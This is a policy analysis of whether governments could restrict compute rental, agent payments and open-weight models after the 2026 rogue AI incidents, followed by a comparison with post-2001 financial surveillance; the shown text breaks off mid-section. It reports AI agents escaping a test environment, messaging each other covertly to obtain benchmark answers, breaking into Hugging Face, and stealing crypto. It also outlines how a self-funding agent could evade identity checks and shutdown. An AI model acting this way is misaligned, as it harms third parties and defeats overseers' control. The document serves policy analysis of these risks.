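# Political feasibility of restricting compute rental, agent payments and open-weight models after a rogue AI incident

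## What would a crackdown restrict, and who could impose it?

A rogue agent is an AI agent that keeps acting without any responsible operator directing it. "Agent" here means a language model wrapped in software that lets it browse the web, run code and use online services over many steps. Mainly specialists worried about such agents until two incidents made the news in 2026. OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during security tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

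Both count as rogue AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and harms, or could harm, others. Neither left a rogue agent at large. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) criticizes the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. The definitions used here depend on who is in control, not on motive.

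Governments could respond to a worse incident by restricting access to the computers, money and model copies a rogue agent would need. Political feasibility is the chance that such a measure is adopted and kept in force, not whether it would work.

### What a rogue agent needs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could fund its own operation. It would earn money online, keep it in a crypto wallet, use it to rent servers, and start copies of itself on other servers so that no single shutdown would end it.

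Servers matter because a capable model normally runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy but cheap to rent. Compute rental is paid remote use of processors in someone else's data centre, which lawyers often call infrastructure as a service. An agent could also steal compute by breaking into a machine, in which case there would be no rental provider and no payment.

If it rents, it has to break even. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

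E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The sums involved are small. One suitable GPU rents for $1–2 an hour according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, or roughly $170–340 for a week of continuous use. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would just cover the cheap end of the range, before any other cost.

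A single LinkedIn post is weak evidence, and the other evidence on whether agents can earn money is mixed. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but that figure dates from October 2025 and is surely too low now. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reported that most platforms in a survey of more than 1,900 crypto projects advertising AI agents gave no clear sign that an agent was executing trades by itself. Agents could also steal money instead of earning it. In one test, an OpenAI agent took crypto from an account it did not own to cover a transaction fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*.

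Last, the agent needs a model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can stop an agent built on the model by closing the account the agent uses. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw it.

### How far current models get

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks scores on 11 simplified tasks that an AI system would have to master to copy itself across the internet. The best model scored below 5% in early 2023, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The tests include passing a bank-style identity check and buying compute from a cloud provider, both steps a crackdown would make harder. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying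 there. Restrictions on rental and payment would therefore affect the steps at which models already do best, and a new identity check would have to be harder to pass than the simulated ones.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research found that open-weight models could copy themselves from one machine to another in up to 33% of attempts, excluding runs in which the model refused. The targets were easy, with no real defences. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with models small enough for cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but had trouble combining them. Larger models, from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 upwards, completed the whole sequence in a simplified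 setting. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Anthropic simplified the experiments substantially. It removed some security steps, according to the Reuters report that KSL carried as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and deny that the experiments show self-replication at all. The critics have a point about current capabilities, but if the forecast is even roughly right, it matters a great deal for policy, because an agent running on hijacked television boxes would not need to rent compute or pay anyone.

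Being able to replicate is also different from being inclined to. The AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported a more worrying result. It tested more than 20 agents under realistic operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to copy themselves when given access to a cluster of servers. The two findings are compatible, because copying itself too often inside a system it has been given is very different from an agent escaping that system.

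### The possible restrictions

| What the agent needs | Possible restriction | Firms it would bind | Who could impose it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Identity checks before rental; a duty to cut off suspicious customers | Cloud companies, smaller GPU hosts, rental marketplaces | Commerce Department, Congress |
| Money | Identity checks on agent payments; freezes; limits on transfers to private wallets | Banks, card networks, crypto exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Treasury Department, Congress |
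| Weights | A licence or ban on publication; removal from download sites | Model developers, hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Congress, perhaps the Commerce Department |

Most of these ideas come from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. For example, a bank asks for a passport before it opens an account. An anti-money-laundering (AML) rule requires a business to keep records, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the state. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and they are also likely to file a suspicious-activity report on a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row.

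An agent payment is one that an AI agent starts or receives without a person approving each transaction. Such payments fit badly with these rules, which assume that the customer is a person or a company. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) notes that the crypto rules were not written with software in mind that makes financial transactions with no human involved.

Stablecoins and self-hosted wallets complicate restrictions on agent payments. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and redeemable from its issuer. The company Circle, for example, issues USDC, redeems each coin for one dollar, and can freeze the coins held at a particular address. A self-hosted wallet, which US rules call an unhosted wallet, is one whose owner holds the keys, with no company in between. It can be an app on a phone, a few words written on paper, or a file on a server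 that only an agent uses.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a current example of an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. The underlying problem extends to other open-weight models because, as the AI Security Institute points out, a developer cannot patch a weakness in a model that other people are hosting.

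Of the official bodies, the Treasury is in the strongest position, because its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network already writes know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules for banks and crypto exchanges, and its sanctions office can forbid Americans to deal with a named person or company. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a government licence to provide an item, or in some cases access to it, to foreign persons. It can also act under emergency powers that the president delegates to it. Both tools aim at foreigners, so an American renting from an American cloud company is harder to reach. Export controls are least suited to open weights, because they work best for shipments to a known buyer, and a published file goes to everyone at once. In Europe, the Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market under the AI Act, but this would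 not remove copies people have already downloaded.

### Adoption, survival and effect

People who argue about these measures are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a government can adopt a measure, others whether it would survive the lawsuits and lobbying that follow, and others whether it would stop or slow a rogue agent.

A restriction can be adopted but not survive, and its effect is a separate question. Suppose a president orders every GPU host to check identities within 30 days of an incident, and the order takes effect but a court strikes it down a year later. In the meantime, it might have delayed a real agent by months, or merely sent it to a host in another country. Qu and colleagues are pessimistic about effect and think centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". Even if they are right, a government may well settle for reducing prevalence. No government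 proposes to drop banks' identity checks, although they have not ended money laundering.

### Five tests

Five tests help to judge the chances of each measure. The first four bear mostly on adoption and survival.

1. Does legal authority already exist? An agency with a statute behind it can issue an order in days or a rule in months. Without one, everything waits for Congress, and an agency that stretches an old law invites a lawsuit.

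2. Is a draft ready? Officials under pressure reach for text that somebody has already written. The Commerce Department proposed an identity rule for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, which gives compute rental a head start over ideas that exist only in think-tank papers.

3. Does the cost fall on a few organised firms or on many unorganised people? A company facing a large bill hires lobbyists. A million users who each lose ten minutes to an identity check mostly grumble. Measures of the second sort tend to pass more easily, unless some organisation takes up the users' cause.

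4. Does the incident point to that target? The Hugging Face break-in pointed awkwardly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that an open-weight Chinese model helped to contain OpenAI's closed one, just as Washington was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Anthropic's July disclosure pointed somewhere else again, to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left a test environment connected to the internet.

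5. Can anyone enforce it? Someone has to notice a violation and be able to reach the violator. This is easiest at a chokepoint, a firm or service that many users depend on and that can refuse, freeze or report them.

The third and fifth tests conflict, because having only a few large cloud companies makes supervision simple, but those companies can afford to fight restrictions.

### One agent, one processor

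Suppose an agent is running on a free trial account that will soon expire. It tries to rent a GPU and pay from its own wallet.

1. It downloads an open-weight model. The hosting site could refuse by removing the file or demanding verified identity. After the first leak of a popular model this hardly matters, since copies are everywhere.

2. It sells articles or code through an online marketplace. The marketplace could refuse to open the account, or to pay out.

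3. A client buys stablecoins at a crypto exchange and sends them to the agent. The exchange could refuse to send coins to a self-hosted wallet, or insist on knowing who owns it.

4. The coins sit in the wallet. No company can close it. The issuer could still freeze the coins, provided someone tells it which address to look at.

5. The agent pays for a week of GPU time. If the host takes crypto through a payment processor, the processor could reject the transfer, and the issuer has another chance to freeze it.

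6. The host turns on the machine. It could have asked for identity documents first. It can also switch the machine off later, after a complaint or because the rent stops.

Six kinds of firm could therefore refuse to serve the agent, though each may be unable to tell that its customer is a program. The agent can also bypass several of them. It can pay in bitcoin, which has no issuer, pass identity checks using a willing person's name, or avoid the payment steps by using a stolen GPU.

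The host is best placed to stop an agent, because switching off the machine stops it however much money it holds. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point of a self-funding agent, though an agent can get around it by copying itself. In their model, a family of copies persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). For example, the family grows if the copies together manage one new rental every two days and hosts close one every three. Slower sign-ups would reduce the rate of new rentals, and a duty to act quickly on complaints would increase the rate of shutdowns.

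## Did the AI incidents of 2026 reverse US deregulation?

The federal government spent 2025 removing AI rules, so any of the restrictions above would have required it to change direction. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made more than 90 recommendations, most of them meant to speed up development. The plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models and recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

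Overriding state AI laws proved harder. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, replied that only Congress could override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

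Much of the industry wanted Congress to do that. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. These figures predate the main 2026 campaign, so the final totals are surely higher.

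Still, the 99–1 vote suggests that the deregulatory consensus was never very broad. Most of Congress was content not to pass federal rules but had not agreed to stop the states from passing their own. In mid-June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

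### A shift in June, before the breach

Federal policy began to change about six weeks before the public heard of any breach. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asked developers to let the government measure their models' cyber capabilities and to give it access up to 30 days before wider release, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Developers were free to decline, but IAPP's *A view from DC* described the order as a pivot toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

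OpenAI published its own proposal the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to write recent state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI was therefore asking for substantial federal regulation, though a company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty.

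Meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports, report accidents to the government and submit to audits by licensed outside organisations. It also overrode state rules for three years, which Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

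The Commerce Department went further than any of these when it used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By the end of June, the administration had a voluntary testing scheme and had also recently used coercion.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do. It had also isolated the test machines from the internet, except for a service that let them install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident that followed.

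The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198.

1. In May and June, during earlier training runs, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages inside the package service. One first reached the internet on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp what it meant.

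2. On July 8 OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. Agents were back on the internet the same day.

3. On July 9 an agent took control of an application that somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

4. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. Over the next two days the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

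5. On July 16 Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

6. On July 19 OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI went public on July 21.

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. The direct damage was small. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

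The incident gives little support for restricting compute rental or agent payments. The agents ran on OpenAI's own processors and got more resources through other people's accounts. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and another to store data. Checking the identity of new customers would not have stopped any of this, because the account holders were genuine.

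### The disclosures that followed

Other developers then found or admitted to incidents of their own. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it suspected was the work of an AI agent |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models had carried out that intrusion |
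| July 30 | Anthropic | Its models had hacked three organisations during tests |
| August 5 | Meta | One of its models had hacked another company during a test |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May |
| September 24 | Australia's prime minister | An OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal on June 18 |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways |
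| September 28 | Transluce, a research lab | Agents had tried and apparently failed to hack a Canadian government website |
| October 9 | Anthropic | A model had sent a false tip to a police website about an unsolved murder |

The incidents had different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave the models internet access in the Anthropic and Meta cases, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. The Anthropic, Meta and Google failures were not independent, because the same contractor, a security startup called Irregular, ran the tests in all three cases.

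The disclosures were also voluntary and uneven, which is about the best argument for a legal duty to report. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find its three incidents. Google had known about its own since July but said nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

Politicians reacted quickly. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In Congress, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

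### The AI Kill Switch Act

That speed is less impressive than it looks, because the sponsors already had a text when the breach became public. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The breach then gave the sponsors an argument and an audience. The second of the five tests applies here.

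The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to make covered companies keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut a system down completely. After an incident, DHS could order the companies to use that ability.

To be covered by the bill, a company must operate an AI system whose training took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that spent $300 million on computing to train a model and earned $400 million from it would be exempt. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported the coverage rules correctly, but The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presented firms earning $500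 million a year from AI and models trained with $100 million of computing power as two separate categories.

Read literally, the revenue test might exempt a model launched in March until the following January, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. By then it would no longer be the most capable model. DHS could probably fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

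Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, a "loss-of-control scenario" in the bill's terms.

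The company would have 15 days to report an incident. DHS, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

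The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower in that DHS must first determine that an incident has already occurred, so it could not act on a forecast. It is also broader, because a loss-of-control scenario need not involve deaths or damage, and a model that altered its safety restrictions without permission might qualify.

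Reports of the penalties differ too. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gave a maximum of $20 million per violation, but the bill sets it at $20 million per day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million per day for other violations. At the emergency rate, a company that defied a shutdown order for 30 days could owe $600 million.

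The bill probably would not have covered the July breach that made it famous. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. A government lawyer could argue that the breach stopped being red-teaming once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the model that did most of the damage was never offered to customers, so the bill's coverage criteria would exclude it anyway.

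The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The idea is popular in the abstract, and it would burden very few firms. Opposition will probably focus on who can order a shutdown. The Next Web pointed out that the power would go to a department run by the Trump administration, which had spent the year in a dispute with Anthropic, and reported critics' worry that officials could use a shutdown order as a political weapon.

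In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the Congress in early January, when unpassed bills lapse.

### The audit bill and its rivals

Obernolte and Trahan turned their June draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, in July. It is longer than Lieu's bill and mostly concerns what developers do before anything goes wrong. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

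| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

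The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

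This bill fits the July breach much better than the Kill Switch Act does. It requires incident reports for "loss of control" of a model, with no exemption for testing. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. A suspension seems less likely, because a breach to get test answers hardly threatened 50 lives.

The emergency procedure would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies might welcome this, because it would replace improvised orders, such as the export controls on Anthropic, with a procedure that has deadlines, a hearing and judicial review.

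The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, a provision aimed at laws like California's SB 53. Trahan dropped this approach on November 19. Her revised version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal standards, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu had said ten days earlier that he would reject any bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

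In the Senate, the Republican majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state laws and let the government block releases it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. Relaying a Reuters report, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed over who should test the models.

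By December 4 there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

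The three bills differ in strictness. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

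### What the bills contain on compute, payments and open weights

| Proposal | Compute rental | Agent payments | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (text of July 13) | Nothing on renting; DHS would consider making a company able to throttle its own model's computing | Nothing | No duty on a developer that only publishes weights; DHS must consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions |
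| FRONTIER Act (text of July 22) | Nothing on renting; computing power only decides who is covered | Nothing | A significant release of weights requires a public report; an emergency order could forbid a release |
| Senate draft (September) | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | A power to block releases might extend to weights |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Not among the main terms | Not among the main terms | Approval before release might extend to weights |
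| SAFE AI Act (December) | Not among the main terms | Not among the main terms | Liability might extend to developers who publish weights |

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, addresses compute rental, but it is an export-control measure that predates the incidents. Among the bills discussed here, legislators looking for a text to adopt in the week after an incident would find several on developers but none on agent payments, including wallets and stablecoins.

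The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers publishing open weights. The Commerce Secretary could restrict particular channels of access, for example by allowing a hosted service but forbidding downloads. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model, and would bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with the developer. That might include a website that kept distributing the files, though a court would have to decide. A developer in China could ignore the order.

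Lieu told CNBC in August that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because nobody can fix a model once people have downloaded and changed it. He did not rule out adding them later to what he called the alert system.

### From voluntary testing to the Accord

While Congress negotiated, the White House built on its June order by inviting the leading AI companies on August 4 to discuss a newly finished framework for cybersecurity testing, which was again voluntary. OpenAI made some concessions itself. It paused the training of its most advanced models on September 26, a day after disclosing that its agents had been using government websites, and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 on safety grounds.

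On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before those standards are settled.

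Even so, the Accord's timetable is much faster than legislation. It allows three months from signature to arrange a first audit, while the July FRONTIER Act would have given large developers at least a year after enactment. The Accord has no penalty for missing the deadline, but companies that want federal contracts or remember the June export controls may feel some pressure to comply.

### Australia's response

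In Australia, by comparison, the government itself was the victim. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into the public-facing portal of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He mainly complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

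Australia had also been moving away from AI regulation. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 shelved an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and its headline suggests that the mood had changed.

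Washington can order OpenAI to do things, or persuade it by other means, while Canberra mostly has to attach conditions to doing business in Australia. A foreign company's late disclosure is an obvious reason to impose one. But a dispute about late disclosure leads to rules for developers, as it did in Washington, and gives no particular reason to regulate GPU hosts or crypto exchanges.

### Did anything reverse?

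One reading of 2026 is that the incidents broke the deregulatory consensus, and a fair amount of evidence supports it. By the end of the year, the president who had revoked the 2023 reporting duties was announcing deadlines for outside audits, and the Republican leader of the Senate was negotiating a power to block releases. The main proposals of December left stronger state rules alone, even though the industry had put so much of its money into the issue of state laws.

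The timing weakens this reading, because the June order, the audit draft, OpenAI's blueprint and the export controls on Anthropic all came before the breach became public. The new models' hacking ability had already alarmed officials in June, and the breach then confirmed that ability in an embarrassing way. The election may also explain the retreat on state laws, since Trahan published her revision about two weeks after Democrats won the House, when her party no longer needed to offer the industry as much for a deal.

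The other reading is that the incidents produced voluntary commitments and many unpassed bills, which was correct as of early December. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had enacted none of the frontier bills, and the Kill Switch Act had not left committee despite its bipartisan sponsors and popular premise. Lieu's rise to chair of the House Democratic caucus improves the bill's chances in 2027, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature.

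The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, though the range of acceptable proposals has widened a lot. A power to block a model's release would have been a fringe idea in Washington in mid-2025. The incidents were mild, with no deaths and limited data theft, so they are weak evidence of what Congress would do after an incident with visible victims. Congress would, however, have many more draft proposals to start from.

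### Why the bills target frontier developers

Nearly every proposal of 2026 targets the companies that build the most capable models. The simple explanation is that these companies' models caused the harm. Lieu argued in August that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google built the models that carried out the intrusions in the main incidents, and an open-weight model helped Hugging Face contain the worst one.

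That explanation cannot be complete, because the Kill Switch Act and the audit draft already targeted frontier developers before the public knew of any breach, as did the earlier state laws they drew on. Frontier developers are convenient to regulate because there are only a handful of them, most are American, and each controls a service it can switch off. A bill on open weights would have to deal with files that anyone can copy, and one on payments would involve thousands of firms that have never thought of themselves as part of AI policy.

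The incidents probably mattered more for what they kept off the agenda. In the same weeks, officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, because these models were catching up with American ones. A breach by an agent running on Kimi K3 would have given supporters of restrictions an example to cite. An agent that rented its own servers with stolen stablecoins would have done the same for supporters of cloud and payment rules, which no member of Congress included in a frontier AI bill.

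## How did the September 11 attacks expand financial surveillance?

Financial regulation was similarly deadlocked before September 11, 2001. Anti-money-laundering bills had bipartisan support, but none had become law. Congress greatly expanded financial surveillance within 45 days of the attacks.

Before the attacks, banks already had to report large cash transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Regulators had required each bank to run a written compliance programme since 1987, and banks had also reported suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more since 1996 (Murphy 2001, *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*). But no federal rule required every bank to verify its customers' identities.

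### The know-your-customer rule of 1998

On December 7, 1998, four federal bank regulators proposed nearly identical rules for monitoring customers. Each bank would have had to establish its customers' identities, find out where their money came from, work out which transactions were normal for each customer, watch for departures, and report any that looked suspicious. A teacher whose account usually received only a salary might have drawn attention by depositing $8,000 from the sale of a car.

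The rule drew strong public opposition. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits and was one of the four regulators, received 254,394 comments, of which only 105 were in favour, according to its *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). Most came from private citizens who called the rule an invasion of privacy. Banks also objected that it would be expensive for small banks and might drive customers to financial firms that did not have to ask such questions.

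The OCC (1999), which supervises national banks, received over 16,000 further comments, nearly all hostile. According to the OCC's *Comptroller Says "Know-Your-Customer" Rule Should Be Rejected* (1999), its head, John Hawke, told Congress on March 4, 1999, before the comment period closed, that regulators should withdraw the rule. All four agencies withdrew it on March 23.

This rule failed because people saw it as spying, and because the banks, which might have defended a milder version, also wanted it dropped. The third of the five tests suggests it should have passed fairly easily, since it would have taken each customer only a few minutes.

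### The bills of 2000

The next attempt targeted foreign banks rather than ordinary customers. The Clinton administration and Jim Leach, the Iowa Republican who chaired the House Banking Committee, backed a bill that would have let the Treasury restrict dealings between US banks and offshore havens. The committee approved it 31–1, but House leaders never brought it to a vote.

Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, pronounced the bill dead. He thought it gave the Treasury secretary too much power. Texas bankers had lobbied hard against it, according to the Associated Press' *Money Laundering Measure Near Dead*. They already filed many reports because they worked near the Mexican border, and feared having to file more. Leach blamed "quiet but effective interest-group opposition".

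The new Bush administration was not keen either. Its chief economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, had warned in 1999 that anti-laundering measures could lead to "Orwellian" surveillance. But Democrats took control of the Senate in June 2001, and Paul Sarbanes of Maryland, who favoured new rules, replaced Gramm as chairman. A few weeks before the attacks, American Banker's *In Focus* reported that the outlook had changed dramatically. Senators had introduced two bipartisan bills on foreign accounts, and Sarbanes had scheduled a hearing for September 12.

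Some law on foreign banks might therefore have passed without the attacks, but a general duty to identify customers was much less likely. None of the pending bills that Murphy described at the end of August 2001 contained such a duty.

### Six weeks in 2001

At first Gramm stood by his opposition to the 2000 bill, calling it "totalitarian" on September 19, according to Weiner and Johnston (2001) in *Roadblocks Cited*. A lobbyist told them that the banking industry still doubted the need for new rules.

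Gramm had shifted his position by the time of Sarbanes's postponed hearing a week later. He accepted that the Treasury secretary needed the power to act, as long as the secretary used regulations instead of orders and people could challenge the decisions (Senate Banking Committee, *The Administration's National Money Laundering Strategy for 2001*, 2002). On October 4 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill 21–0, and the American Bankers Association said it "strongly supports" the effort (UPI, 2001).

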